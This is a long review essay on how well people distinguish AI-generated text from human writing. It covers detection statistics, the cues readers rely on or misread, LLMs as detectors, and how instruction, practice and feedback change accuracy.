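This strict rule is sometimes right. In one of the studies, two expert poets both identified the AI poem, but two people guessing would both do so a quarter of the time. However, the rule also excludes the two admissions raters mentioned earlier, who scored 97% and 99%. To get those scores they must have judged dozens of statements, too many to do that well by guessing.

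The problem is that the method ignores how many texts each person judged. If N readers judge m texts each, and their average accuracy is p, the variance of that average is

[p(1 − p)/m + s²(1 − 1/m)] / N

where s is the standard deviation of the readers' true accuracies. (This leaves out differences between texts.) Ramos's version is p(1 − p)/N. The two are equal if everyone judges a single text, or if s² is as large as it can possibly be, which means that some readers are always right and all the others are always wrong. In any other case, Ramos's intervals are too wide.

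Fiedler and Döpke's study, one of the 30 in the review, shows how much difference this can make. They tested 63 university lecturers on excerpts of academic writing, and the lecturers recognised 57% of the AI excerpts and 64% of the human ones. That is a d′ of 0.53, about what Milička and colleagues found in readers who had received feedback. Ramos's method gives an interval of about 48% to 72%, so the result counts as indistinguishable from chance. If each lecturer judged ten excerpts, and their true accuracies had a standard deviation of ten points, the interval would be about 56% to 65%.

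Using the number of judgments would err in the other direction, because one person's judgments are related to each other, and so are different people's judgments of the same text. If a thousand people read the same three pairs of stories, the result would be very precise for those pairs, but we would learn little about AI fiction in general. This is another reason to give weight to Kalashnikova and colleagues, who used 500 texts. Their 59% would also exceed Ramos's threshold, which is 56.7% for 214 readers.

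The studies in the review still do not show strong ability. Ramos reports average accuracy of 58% for application statements, essays and academic manuscripts. In the larger of the two text results clearly above 50%, 576 Hungarian readers of narrative texts were right 66% of the time. A study of social media accounts had 565 participants, enough to detect fairly modest ability, but they performed at about chance, and one of the study's two results was clearly below 50%.

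### Why the scores vary so much

Genre has some effect on how well readers do. Within a single study, Kalashnikova and colleagues found that structured and factual texts were easier to identify than more complex genres. Accuracy varies much more between studies, but the readers, models and prompts also differ. In the studies that Ramos reviewed, university instructors had a 28% chance of recognising machine translations from English into Arabic, and trainee teachers were right 49.9% of the time about essays in the style of 17-year-olds. In *Chatbots versus retina specialists in answering real-world retina questions*, readers were right 83.1% of the time about answers on eye disease.

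The human texts may be part of the reason. A specialist answering a patient's question has little reason to write like a chatbot, but personal profiles and school essays follow conventions that an LLM can easily copy, and many people write them in a stiff, generic way.

Longer texts should be easier to identify because they contain more evidence. If every 100 words gave independent evidence with a d′ of 0.2, 1,000 words would give a d′ of 0.2 × √10, or 0.63. The real gain is probably smaller, because an author's habits repeat and later passages add less new evidence. Chein and colleagues list length among the factors that can affect accuracy.

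However, extra text only helps readers who know which cues to look for. Experienced surgeons in one of Ramos's studies read whole manuscripts of about 2,500 words and were right 54% of the time. The nonexperts in Russell and colleagues' study read complete articles and did little better than guessing. A longer text might even reduce accuracy for readers who mistake signs of AI writing for signs of human writing and vice versa.

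Switching from single texts to pairs should add only a few points for readers like these, so the difference in format can't explain most of a 20-point gap between two studies.

Warning people beforehand could matter more. In the small chat experiment described earlier, people did far better with a warning than without one, though 21 participants are too few to show how large the effect is. A warning can make people pay attention to cues during the conversation, when they can still ask questions to test their partner. It can also just make them more likely to answer "AI".

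Nearly all reading experiments ask people to judge who wrote each text, which warns them that some may be AI-generated. People therefore probably do better on average in these experiments than in daily life, even if their underlying ability is the same.

Prompting can turn a positive d′ into a negative one. In the split-screen chats at UC San Diego, d′ against GPT-4.5 fell from about +0.51 to −0.87 when the model had a persona to play. LLaMa-3.1-405B, an open-weight model from Meta, passed as human 56% of the time with a persona, a d′ of −0.21. A result for any model is therefore a result for the model and its instructions together. Köbis and Mossink's selection of poems had a similar effect without any change to the prompt. An experiment that uses the first response to a plain request may well overestimate how well people would do against someone trying to deceive them.

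### How far above zero the average reader is

The table gives the main results for untrained readers as d′. Where readers judged texts one at a time and only overall accuracy is available, d′ is calculated assuming an even mix of human and AI texts and no bias towards either answer.

| Study | What people judged | Result | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jakesch and colleagues | Self-presentations, one at a time | 51.7% correct | 0.09 |
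| Kalashnikova and colleagues | Texts in ten genres, one at a time | 59% correct | 0.46 |
| Chein and colleagues | Short general and scientific texts, one at a time | 57% correct | 0.35 |
| Chein and colleagues | Social media comments, in pairs | 78% correct | 1.09 |
| Milička and colleagues, no feedback | Czech passages, in pairs | 55.4% correct | 0.19 |
| *Bot or not* | Short stories, in pairs | 40% and 52% correct | −0.36 and 0.07 |
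| Jones and colleagues | Five-minute chats, GPT-4 or a human | 46% hits, 33% false alarms | 0.34 |
| Yan and colleagues | Chat teammates, no warning | 31.7% hits, 27.6% false alarms | 0.12 |

The average untrained reader's accuracy is near chance, but most of the values in the table are small and positive, which suggests some ability. A simple average of the table wouldn't mean much because the studies differ in many ways, including how hard the researchers tried to make the AI text difficult to spot. For ordinary prose from a fairly plain prompt, and readers who know that some of it is AI, a d′ of about 0.2 to 0.5 seems reasonable, which corresponds to being right 54–60% of the time on an even mix of human and AI text. This estimate rests mostly on models that are no longer current, and it doesn't apply to text that someone has prompted or selected to pass as human, where d′ can fall to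 zero or below.

An ability this weak is of little use for judging any one text. A reader with a d′ of 0.35 and no bias toward either answer labels 57% of AI texts as AI, but also 43% of human texts.

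## Which features of a text readers use, and which would work

Readers may fail to tell AI text from human text because the two don't differ in any way a reader could use, or because readers overlook or misinterpret the differences. Practice can help only in the second case.

Lie detection raises the same question. *Five Reasons Why I Am Skeptical That Indirect or Unconscious Lie Detection Is Superior to Direct Deception Detection* argues that people are poor at it mainly because lying produces no dependable signal. The signs vary between liars and situations, so nobody can know in advance which to look for. Most of the evidence suggests that AI text, by contrast, does contain dependable signs.

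### The lens model

The psychologist Egon Brunswik developed a way of describing such judgments in the mid-twentieth century, known as the lens model. A judge can't observe the fact in question (here, who wrote the text) and has to infer it from cues. Each cue has a validity, which is how well it predicts the fact, and the judge gives each cue some weight, deserved or not. Later psychologists put this into a formula. Leaving out a term for cues that nobody measured, it is

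r = G × Rₑ × Rₛ

where r is the correlation between a reader's judgments and the truth. Rₑ is how well the best weighted combination of cues predicts the truth, and Rₛ is how well a weighted combination of the same cues predicts the reader's judgments. G is the correlation between the two sets of predictions, so it measures whether the reader uses the cues in the right way. If Rₑ and Rₛ are both 0.9, r can still be anything from +0.81 to −0.81, depending on G. A reader can therefore have excellent evidence, apply a consistent rule to it, and be consistently wrong.

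Laubrock splits the reader's side of the model into two parts, following earlier research on how people judge personality. A reader has to notice a cue and know whether it suggests that a human or an AI wrote the text.

### Short answers, judged by people and by a formula

Zhao and colleagues used the same texts to measure which features readers rely on and which distinguish AI writing from human writing. The texts were answers to the Strange Stories test, in which people read a short story involving, for example, a lie or a misunderstanding and explain why a character acted as they did. The team paired human answers with answers from GPT-4 or GPT-5, and used only correct ones so that nobody could identify the author by a mistake about the story. Each of 3,824 people judged one pair, trying to identify either the AI's answer or the human's.

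The team then measured 12 features of each answer, including length, typing errors, punctuation, repetition and tone. They chose these features from the reasons judges had given for their choices. A logistic regression on these features, here a weighted sum of the differences between the two answers, identified the human answer 98.3% of the time for GPT-4 and 92.5% of the time for GPT-5.

People did much worse than the formula, especially with GPT-5. Their d′ values need rescaling before they can be compared with those from other studies, because Zhao and colleagues used the d′ formula for single texts, which gives values √2 times too large for a forced choice. Dividing the published 0.77 by √2 gives 0.54, about equal to the 0.55 of the Czech readers who received feedback in Milička and colleagues' study.

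| AI answers by | Readers looked for | Published d′ | Rescaled d′ | Overlap | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | The AI | 1.36 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4 | The human | 1.10 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5 | The AI | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5 | The human | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.35 |

The rescaled values are probably still about a tenth too low, because the team calculated d′ separately for each pair of answers, from only eight judgments per task, and corrected extreme rates. Even a pair that all eight people got right would score only 2.56. This error is small compared with the gap between people and the formula, whose accuracy converts to a d′ of 3.0 for GPT-4 and 2.0 for GPT-5.

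The last two columns compare the weights that best predicted the true author with the weights that best predicted people's choices. Overlap runs from 0 to 1 and ignores direction, so it is high if people relied on the informative features, even if they drew the wrong conclusion from them. Alignment runs from −1 to 1 and takes direction into account, so it is closely related to G. Both fell from GPT-4 to GPT-5. When people looked for the human in GPT-5 pairs, the overlap of 0.57 was not reliably higher than randomly shuffling the features would give.

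Much of the trouble came from readers' reliance on length. They correctly took GPT-4's longer answers as a sign of AI. GPT-5's answers were about as long as human ones but had denser punctuation and fewer typing errors. Readers still gave length substantial weight and made little use of punctuation or typing errors. However, the frequent chatbot users who were better at finding GPT-5's answer no longer relied on length and used punctuation and typing errors correctly.

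The formula learned its weights from labelled pairs, while each person saw one pair with no label, so we shouldn't expect an untrained reader to reach 93%. But that doesn't explain why people did so much worse when asked to find the human than when asked to find the AI. The pairs were the same for both questions, so the difference must come from how people read them.

The study also compared people's explanations of their choices with the features that predicted those choices. With GPT-4's answers, the two matched fairly well, with an alignment of 0.64 when people were looking for the AI and 0.62 when they were looking for the human. With GPT-5's answers, the features people named when looking for the AI overlapped with the predictive ones no more than expected by chance. So asking readers which cues they use is informative, but it isn't enough to establish which cues guide their choices.

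### Language models as readers

GPT-5 judged the same pairs as people did, also without being given labelled examples. Its alignment was 0.92 in both tasks, and it was right about nine times in ten.

Desai and colleagues tested newer LLMs on a far wider range of text, covering news, fiction, student essays, peer reviews and academic papers. Each LLM judged who had written a single document, without examples or web access. In a corpus of 36,427 documents, Gemini 4 Carbon identified 97% of the fully AI-generated texts, as did the detector Pangram 4.1. Of 9,687 English texts by people, Carbon wrongly flagged one and Pangram none. If we treat these rates as coming from one test, Carbon's d′ is about 5.5, compared with 0.2 to 0.5 for ordinary readers.

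Bradley Emi, a co-author of the paper, works at Pangram Labs, which sells the detector. The result does little to promote the company's product, since general-purpose LLMs did equally well, in one case for less than a tenth of the price. However, one robustness check depends on Pangram. It used 1,000 news articles that appeared after the LLMs' release, and nobody knew the true authors, so it measured how often the LLMs agreed with Pangram (93–98% of the time), not how often they were right.

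Other checks are more independent. One tested whether the LLMs were recognising documents from their training data. On 200 stories newer than that data, accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the older fiction. Another tested whether they were relying on dates, since a text from 2015 can't be by ChatGPT. Replacing every year with 2026 in 190 documents changed at most four of the verdicts that Carbon, Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol gave on the prose. Running the same prompt again changed about as many.

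*Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows that accuracy depends heavily on the reader. In the study, 15 LLMs judged the same 16,000 texts, 1,000 of them human. LLMs from 2023 and early 2024 called nearly everything human and averaged 52.0% accuracy, while those from 2026 averaged 93.7%. LLMs were not consistently better at judging their own writing, so self-recognition alone can't explain the newer ones' accuracy.

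None of this proves that people could see the same differences, since an LLM might pick up shifts in word frequency too slight for a person to notice. But the five frequent LLM users in Russell and colleagues' study judged articles by reading alone and were nearly perfect as a group, so people can see at least some of the evidence in ordinary articles.

### Cues that mislead

Jakesch and colleagues show most clearly how untrained readers miss AI-generated text. They measured about 180 features of the profiles in their experiments and reduced them to 15. For each, they estimated how it affected readers' suspicion and how it related to whether AI or a human wrote the profile. The table gives some of the results as odds ratios. A value above 1 means the feature pointed toward AI, and a value below 1 means it pointed toward a human.

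| Feature of the profile | Readers' judgments | True author |
|---|---|---|
| Repetitive content | 1.08 | 1.47 |
| Nonsensical content | 1.11 | 1.23 |
| Grammatical problems | 1.05 | 0.85 |
| Long words | 1.03 | 0.78 |
| Rare word pairs | 1.04 | 0.67 |
| Contractions | 0.95 | 1.13 |
| First-person pronouns | 0.93 | 0.99 (no reliable link) |
| Family words | 0.91 | 1.01 (no reliable link) |

Readers were right to suspect repetition and nonsense, though they gave repetition much less weight than it deserved. They associated grammatical problems, long words, rare word pairs and contractions with the wrong kind of author, mistaking signs of human writing for signs of AI writing or the reverse. They also tended to think a profile was human if it used "I" or mentioned family, although AI profiles did both about as often as human ones.

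That isn't surprising, because the team made the AI profiles by further training GPT-2 and GPT-3 on tens of thousands of real profiles from Airbnb, OkCupid and the freelancing site Guru. Real profiles often mention spouses, children and hometowns, so the generated ones did too. Subject matter is one of the easiest things for an LLM to copy, yet people apparently treat these subjects as a sign that a human wrote the profile.

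*Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities* (2026) found a similar mistake among readers of online health advice, who often took emotion as a sign of a human author and relied on flawed ideas about grammar and style. It adds that once LLMs routinely produce warm, personal advice, readers may be able to infer less from warmth even when a person wrote the advice.

Jakesch and colleagues also asked a separate group of 1,300 people only whether profiles were nonsensical, repetitive or ungrammatical, not who wrote them. A rule that classed a profile as AI-generated if at least one in three of its labellers found it nonsensical or repetitive was right 58.8% of the time, against 51.7% for readers who judged authorship directly. The rule had a small advantage because it used labels from two or three people for each profile. Still, people could evidently see some valid cues, but lost most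 of the benefit by combining them with bad ones.

Milička and colleagues asked Czech readers which passage in each pair was easier to read, and then which one a human had written. The readers found the AI passage easier to read about 70% of the time, yet they tended to assume that the more readable passage was the human one. Among those who received no feedback, the odds of a right answer were almost eight times higher when the human passage seemed more readable than when the AI passage did.

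Anyone who always followed this assumption would have been right about 30% of the time, which may explain why a few readers in that group were consistently wrong. Always choosing the *less* readable passage as human would have been right about 70% of the time, which is better than the average of the group that received feedback. To do this, a reader would only have needed to know that the AI passage was usually the more readable one. However, asking about readability first may have led people to rely on it more than they otherwise would.

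The same readers expected AI text to be static (heavy on nouns), carefully prepared and highly cohesive, like an administrative document. This expectation helped them when GPT-4o's passage fit the description better than the human one, but misled them when the human passage was stiffer.

Such stereotypes can harm human writers. The nonexperts in Russell and colleagues' study took neutral writing and any "fancy" or uncommon word as signs of AI. They wrongly flagged many of the human articles, because these came from publications such as the Associated Press and *Scientific American*, where writers are expected to keep a neutral tone.

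Some readers also seem to treat falsehood as a sign of AI writing. In *Interrupting the Chain* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), 504 people judged the origin and truth of news fragments, with the AI fragments written by LLMs no newer than GPT-4o. People identified 58.6% of the fake AI fragments as AI but only 44.6% of the truthful ones. Perhaps they reasoned that machines make things up, but this comparison can't rule out that the fake fragments were just worse written. The paper gives no matching figures for true and false human news, so we also can't tell whether people suspected false human stories just as much. The exact numbers call for some caution, because the paper's overall figure of 58.4% for AI text fits the other two only if almost none of the AI text was truthful.

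If the pattern is real, readers would be least likely to recognise AI text when it is accurate, and they might accuse a human reporter who got a story wrong of using a chatbot.

### Why readers agree when they are wrong

If readers made independent mistakes, one person's error would often cancel another's, but shared cues prevent this. Stanford HAI's *Was this written by a human or AI?* (2023), an article about the experiments on profiles, describes the result as low accuracy with high agreement. Agreement between individual readers was actually low, with a kappa of only 0.07, but even that much matters when we combine many opinions.

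Suppose that half of AI-written profiles and half of human-written profiles mention family. Each reader has a 63% chance of calling a profile human if it mentions family, and a 63% chance of calling it AI if it doesn't. Readers would then be right half of the time, and the agreement between them (kappa) would be 0.07, as in the experiments.

If 25 of these readers vote, the majority will give the answer that the family cue suggests on about 91% of profiles. Two separate panels of 25 would each be right only half of the time, even though their agreement on about 84% of profiles would look like strong confirmation. If the cue were misleading rather than useless, a majority vote would be less accurate than a single reader. The majority vote of Russell and colleagues' five experts was so accurate because each expert used cues that worked and they seldom made the same mistake.

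Readers' shared mistakes are also predictable. Jakesch and colleagues trained classifiers on readers' past judgments, then used the classifiers to choose the 20% of a large set of generated profiles that should seem most human. New readers called these profiles human 65.7% of the time, compared with 51.7% for profiles that people had written. The researchers used the same LLMs as before and only selected the output that matched readers' wrong ideas.

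### Cues that work better

Spelling and grammar mistakes were the most consistent sign of a human author. This held for profiles by GPT-2 and GPT-3, articles by GPT-4o and short answers by GPT-5, but many readers ignored the mistakes or took them as a sign of AI. In Milička and colleagues' group without feedback, people who believed that AI writes grammatically scored higher. Of the nine attitudes tested, only this one predicted accuracy in that group, and the link was too strong to be likely by chance, even with nine tests.

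A few errors are some evidence that a person wrote a text, but clean prose is only weak evidence of AI, because many people write carefully or use a spellchecker. Errors are also very easy to fake, since anyone can add one to a chatbot's text.

Knowing which particular words LLMs overuse helps readers recognise their text. In Russell and colleagues' study, nonexperts suspected fancy words in general, while experts looked for specific ones such as "testament", "crucial" and "vibrant". The experts noticed that human journalists repeat "says", while LLMs switch to "notes" or "explains". They also looked for formulaic sentences and optimistic but vague conclusions. However, the expert who relied most on vocabulary identified only 80% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's articles, compared with 97% of GPT-4o's, and wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in the Claude round.

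Desai and colleagues' study adds some newer candidates, taken from explanations given by LLMs. The LLMs often cited hedged claims as a sign of AI prose, and themes or morals stated outright as a sign of AI ideas. The strongest LLMs could also tell OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's models apart with about 98% accuracy, and largely agreed on what distinguished them. They associated GPT models with hedging and aphorisms, Claude with dry wit and quiet endings, and Gemini with stacked adjectives and clichés. So a reader who learns one "AI style" may be learning the habits of one company's models.

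An LLM can judge well and still describe its reasons badly, so these explanations need to be treated with care. In Zhao and colleagues' study, GPT-5 reported treating detail, readability and an analytical tone as signs of AI, but when making its choices it used all three as signs of a human. The alignment between its stated and actual use of cues was about 0.30, lower than people's. Desai and colleagues found that the cues their LLMs cited match earlier analyses of AI writing, which supports those cues better than the LLMs' explanations alone.

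Specific detail is one cue that is hard to classify. Many readers in Jakesch and colleagues' study named it as a sign of a human author, and Desai and colleagues' LLMs cited precise factual and technical detail as evidence that a person had supplied the ideas. But Yuan and colleagues found that it could also lead LLM judges to mistake AI text for human text. A detail that a reader has checked and found correct is probably better evidence of a human author than one that only sounds specific, though LLMs can supply correct details too.

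Which features are useful also depends on genre. Laubrock trained language models on 2,000 correctly labelled news texts, which improved their judgments of authorship for newspaper articles and textbook summaries. For chat messages, the training reversed their judgments, so that they rated human messages as more AI-like than AI ones. The features that separate a journalist's writing from an LLM's evidently don't work for telling a student's texts to friends from an LLM's imitation of them. A person who has learned to spot AI in news articles could well make the same mistake with chat messages.

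## What instruction, practice and feedback change

Untrained readers overlook or misinterpret much of the evidence in AI text, so teaching could plausibly help. But a lesson may just make readers more suspicious, so a higher hit rate alone doesn't show that the lesson worked.

### Short lessons

*Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (2019), which used text from GPT-2, gave an early hint that training matters. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, did poorly. More than 70% of their "definitely" answers were "definitely human", although half of the passages were machine-written. The team then tested a group it called expert raters, who were right over 70% of the time about the longest passages. Later papers describe these raters as trained, but they were different people from the crowd workers, so training may not explain the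 whole difference.

Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, tested lessons more systematically. They recruited 780 people on Mechanical Turk and gave each person five stories, five local news articles or five recipes. Without a lesson, readers were right 57.9% of the time when the machine texts came from GPT-2 and 49.9% when they came from its successor, GPT-3.

Another 1,170 people did the GPT-3 version after a short lesson. Some read instructions to look for repetition and factual mistakes, along with a warning that grammar, spelling and style could mislead. Others practised on three examples, guessing who wrote each one and then seeing the right answer with a short explanation. The rest practised on three pairs of texts, each pair containing one human-written and one machine-written text, with the same explanations. Accuracy was 52% after the instructions,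 55% after the examples and 53% after the pairs. Only the improvement after the examples was statistically significant, and it wasn't significant within any one genre.

The paper also reports hit rates (under the name "recall") and how often people answered "human". Since about half of the texts were machine-written, these two figures determine the false-alarm rate:

F = 2M − H

where M is the share of all texts that readers called machine-written. The table averages the rates over the three genres.

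| Machine text | Lesson | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | None | 48% | 32% | 0.41 | +0.27 |
| GPT-3 | None | 36% | 35% | 0.02 | +0.37 |
| GPT-3 | Instructions | 39% | 35% | 0.11 | +0.32 |
| GPT-3 | Examples | 50% | 39% | 0.27 | +0.14 |
| GPT-3 | Pairs | 50% | 45% | 0.13 | +0.06 |

The examples and the pairs raised the hit rate by about the same amount, so counting only the AI texts people caught would make the two lessons look equally effective. But the pairs mostly made people more suspicious, and they wrongly flagged ten more human texts in every hundred, compared with four more after the examples. The margin of error on each d′ is at least 0.1, so only the examples clearly improved people's ability to tell the texts apart.

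The readers who practised on pairs did worse, which is a little surprising because they saw twice as many texts. Perhaps this is because they then had to judge single texts, with nothing to compare them to.

The examples seem to have worked partly by correcting people's idea of what a machine can write. Accuracy rose most for stories, from 48% to 57%, and Clark and colleagues suggest that the examples helped people overcome a belief that machines can't be creative. When people explained their answers, the share of comments about the text's content rose from 25% to 50%, while comments about form, such as grammar and style, became less common.

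A gain of 0.25 in d′ is still small, but the lesson was only three texts long, so the result is weak evidence about what a longer course could do.

### A longer game

Dugan and colleagues had people practise for much longer. Their game asked players to find the sentence where a human text turned into machine text. Players earned five points for stopping at the right sentence, lost a point for each sentence they were late, and got nothing if they stopped too early.

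The players were students in two sections of a university course on artificial intelligence. One section got basic instructions and had to play for half an hour for a fixed amount of extra credit. The other got a detailed guide, with a list of typical machine errors, annotated examples and common pitfalls. These students earned credit in proportion to their points, up to 500 points. At their average score, a student would need about 230 rounds to reach 500.

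Scores rose with the number of rounds played in the section with the guide and the incentive (a correlation of 0.42), but not in the other section (−0.06). A correlation shows how consistently scores rose, not by how much. Over all rounds, the first group averaged 2.13 points and the second 1.97, compared with 1.31 for guessing.

The improvement has several possible reasons. The students who improved had the guide and the incentive, but they also played more rounds, averaging 148 each in the final data, compared with 46 in the other section. In an exit survey, having read the guide was the best predictor of a player's score, but the link was weak, and the students who read it may have been more motivated.

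Players may have scored higher without getting better at detection. Later sentences earned more points on average, so a player could improve their score just by learning to wait. Some students noticed this and always chose the end of the passage. Dugan and colleagues removed any run of five or more identical answers, which affected 61 of the 241 players, but that wouldn't exclude players who had merely become slower to stop. Becoming slower to stop is equivalent to a change in response bias. It could raise scores just as a gain in sensitivity could, so researchers can't tell the two apart from points alone.

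The reasons players gave are better evidence that there was something to learn. Players who objected to a sentence because it defied common sense, was irrelevant or contradicted an earlier one averaged more than 2.5 points, compared with 1.78 for those who objected to its grammar. A guide that told players to worry less about grammar and more about whether the text made sense would have been useful at the time.

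Training people to spot errors such as a recipe that says to whisk the eggs before cracking them would be much less useful now, because few current LLMs make such errors. Dugan and colleagues said in 2023 that people would need to keep training themselves because the errors "have evolved and will continue to evolve".

### Feedback after every judgment

Milička and colleagues ran the clearest test of feedback. They randomly assigned 254 native Czech speakers, mostly students and graduates, to two groups that did the same task, but only one group saw the right answer after each pair of passages. Nobody received a list of cues, so any improvement had to come from what people worked out for themselves.

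The texts came from a collection of written, spoken and online Czech. Each pair contained the original continuation of a text and GPT-4o's continuation, both about 100 words long. Each person saw 17 scored pairs, plus three that checked whether they were paying attention. For every pair, they said which passage was easier to read, which one a human had written and how sure they were. People in the feedback group then saw which passage was the human one.

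Accuracy was 65.1% with feedback (95% confidence interval 62.4–67.8%) and 55.4% without it (52.0–58.7%). Greater suspicion of AI can't explain the difference, because the task was a forced choice.

These averages understate what people had learned by the end, since they include the early pairs. The team estimated that accuracy in the feedback group rose by 0.053 log-odds per trial. The log-odds of a probability p is

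ln [p / (1 − p)]

which is 0 at 50% and 0.62 at 65.1%. Adding 0.053 multiplies the odds of a right answer by 1.054. There are 16 steps from the first scored pair to the last, so the total rise is 16 × 0.053 = 0.85, and the odds more than double.

If the group's average of 65.1% applies to the middle of the session, accuracy rose from about 55% on the first pair to 74% on the last, and sensitivity (d′) rose from about 0.2 to 0.9. The starting accuracy is close to the average of the group without feedback, as we'd expect if the groups began equally able.

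The slope is uncertain, however. Its confidence interval runs from 0.027 to 0.079, equivalent to a rise from 60% to 70% at the low end and from 50% to 78% at the high end. It also assumes steady improvement in log-odds. The actual results vary from one trial to the next because each point on the curve comes from only about 127 people, so it's unclear from them whether people were still improving at the end. Continuing the line for another 17 pairs would predict about 88%, but people may well level off long before that. Russell and colleagues' experts did far better still, with no additional training, so there is at least plenty of room to improve.

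Without feedback, accuracy fell by an estimated five percentage points or so over the session (a slope of −0.012 per trial), which could easily be due to chance. The top of the confidence interval corresponds to a rise of only about four points. The team analysed the two groups separately, but the difference between the slopes is nearly four times the standard error of that difference, so feedback almost certainly affected how accuracy changed over the session.

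Much of the improvement seems to have come from people relying less on the mistaken idea that the more readable passage is the human-written one. Without feedback, the odds of a right answer were 7.9 times higher when the human passage seemed easier to read, compared with 3.4 times higher with feedback.

We can estimate from these ratios that both groups were right a little over 80% of the time when the human passage seemed easier to read. When the AI passage seemed easier, accuracy was about 43% without feedback and 58% with it. Almost all of the difference between the groups therefore came from pairs in which the usual assumption about readability was wrong. These estimates are rough because the ratios come from a statistical model that also adjusts for other factors.

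Feedback weakened other stereotypes too. People who received it no longer did reliably better when GPT-4o's passage was more static, prepared, cohesive or varied in topic than the human one. A few people without feedback were wrong most of the time, but nobody with feedback was. Feedback also made people's confidence a better guide to whether they were right.

It's less clear which valid cues people learned. They may have learned to spot repetition that came from the experiment's set-up. The team ran GPT-4o at temperature 0, which makes it always choose the most likely next word, and asked for at least 5,000 words. Long texts generated this way can become repetitive. In the paper's example, a mushroom expert in the AI passage begins four sentences in a row with "I love". A reader who learns to look for such repetition would do well in the experiment, but less well on ordinary chatbot output.

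### When feedback doesn't help

In Jakesch and colleagues' study, people who read professional profiles did little better than guessing, even with immediate feedback. Feedback can correct a wrong idea about how to recognise AI-generated text, but it can't help much if the texts contain little evidence to use instead.

Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar result with a newer model. In the first stage of their study, 2,452 volunteers judged Reddit posts and versions rewritten by GPT-5.4. The volunteers saw hints about what to look for and, after every judgment, the right answer. Across 21,263 judgments, they were right 51.3% of the time.

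The volunteers judged only 8.7 posts each on average, so most had little chance to learn. But by the estimate above, the Czech readers improved from 55% to about 65% after just eight pairs. One likely reason for the difference is that GPT-5.4 was told to sound like a real Reddit user and to avoid several well-known signs of AI writing, including lists of three and too many dashes.

The format of the task may also affect how much readers learn from feedback. When two passages continue the same text, readers who are told the right answer can see how a person and a machine handled the same material. With a single post, they learn only whether a person or a machine wrote it, and have to work out for themselves which of its features mattered. No experiment described here gave the same readers feedback in both formats.

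### Practice without answers

People who judge many texts without learning the answers seem to improve hardly at all. In Kalashnikova and colleagues' study, people judged about 37 texts each, and the learning effect was 0.1–0.2%, which the team calls practically negligible. This fits the flat slope of the Czech readers who got no feedback. Without feedback, people practise applying their ideas but don't find out which ones are wrong.

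*Can Humans Tell?* appears to contradict this. It reports that accuracy improved over the first 15–20 news fragments, then declined after about 30, and it attributes the decline to fatigue. Participants also answered "fake" increasingly often late in the session.

Neither part of this curve is good evidence about ability. Nearly all the fragments were machine-written, so anyone who became more suspicious would seem to become more accurate. "Fake" was also a judgement about whether the news was true, not about who wrote it. More "fake" answers could mean that people had become tired or more cynical about the news, without any change in how well they recognised AI text.

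The decline also depends on very few people. The study collected 2,318 judgments from 1,054 participants, so at most 43 people could have judged 30 or more fragments, even if everyone else judged only one. Those who continued that long may also have differed from those who stopped early, so comparing early and late judgments may not show how any one person changed. It's quite plausible that people tire after 30 news fragments, but a proper test would follow the same people throughout and use an even mix of human and AI text.

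### Written guides

A written guide is the easiest kind of training to provide, since one group can write it for everyone else to use. English Wikipedia's editors compile a page called "Signs of AI writing" from what they notice in suspicious articles, and other editors use it to decide what to flag.

In *Contextuality and Contradictions*, Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) studied 11,882 of these flags from October 2024 to September 2026. About half included a reason. The team did not verify who wrote the articles, so the study can show how the guide affects editors' explanations, but not whether it makes editors more accurate.

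The guide does seem to narrow what editors say. To measure this, the team used Heaps' law, which describes how the number of different words, V, grows with the total number of words, N:

V = K × N^β

K is a constant, and a lower β means new words appear more slowly. β was 0.44 for reasons that cited the guide and 0.60 for the others. Doubling the text would therefore add 36% more distinct words for reasons that cited the guide and 52% more for the others. The gap remained when the team compared samples of equal size.

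Narrower explanations could mean that editors have stopped naming irrelevant features and now name the few that work, in which case their d′ should have risen. But they could equally be copying the guide's vocabulary to justify suspicions they already had, which would make their explanations more uniform without changing their judgments.

The explanations have also become shorter. The typical explanation named five features in January 2026 and two in August. Since July, more than half have cited the AI noticeboard, a page where editors coordinate the clean-up of AI text, and many contain only a link to it. We can tell from such a flag that other editors had already noticed the article, but not what was wrong with its prose.

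Three editors placed about 70% of the flags, so these figures reflect a small group more than Wikipedia as a whole. The shift towards bare links still appears when those three are excluded, but it comes later and is smaller.

Even if the guide works on Wikipedia, it may not work elsewhere. Wikipedia editors often treat a promotional or enthusiastic tone as a sign of AI. But when Morgenstern and colleagues surveyed high school and university students in Vermont, the students tended to name a neutral tone with no emotion or opinions. Both groups could be right about the texts they usually read, because an LLM could be too enthusiastic for an encyclopaedia and too bland for a conversation with friends. A teacher who used Wikipedia's list in the classroom might therefore suspect the students who were most enthusiastic about their topic.

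The best evidence on how much a guide helps by itself still comes from Clark and colleagues' experiment. Its instructions raised d′ by only about 0.09, which is within the margin of error, and didn't make people noticeably more suspicious. They were brief, easy to skip and about GPT-3. A detailed, current guide might well do better, but we can't tell from the Wikipedia study whether it does.

### Explained verdicts and hints

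Software can point out what to look for in the text people are reading, instead of giving them a general list. Shu and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial with 1,277 people, who made 14,789 judgments of Reddit posts and GPT-5.4's rewrites. Some people saw only the post. Others also saw a few short hints from an LLM, each beginning "Look for", without being told who had written the post.

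Hints from an LLM with no special training hardly helped. People were right 51.2% of the time with them and 50.2% without. The team also trained an LLM to write the kind of hints people said they preferred, but these did not raise accuracy on AI texts either. Asking readers whether an explanation is good is therefore a poor way to find out whether it helps them.

The hints that did work came from a method the team calls HD-RL. The team used the 21,263 judgments from the first stage of the study to train a model that predicts how people will answer when they see a given post with given hints. An LLM then wrote many hints for new posts, and the prediction model estimated how likely readers were to answer correctly after seeing each one. The LLM's training rewarded the hints with the highest estimates. With HD-RL hints, people in the trial were right 63.8% of the time.

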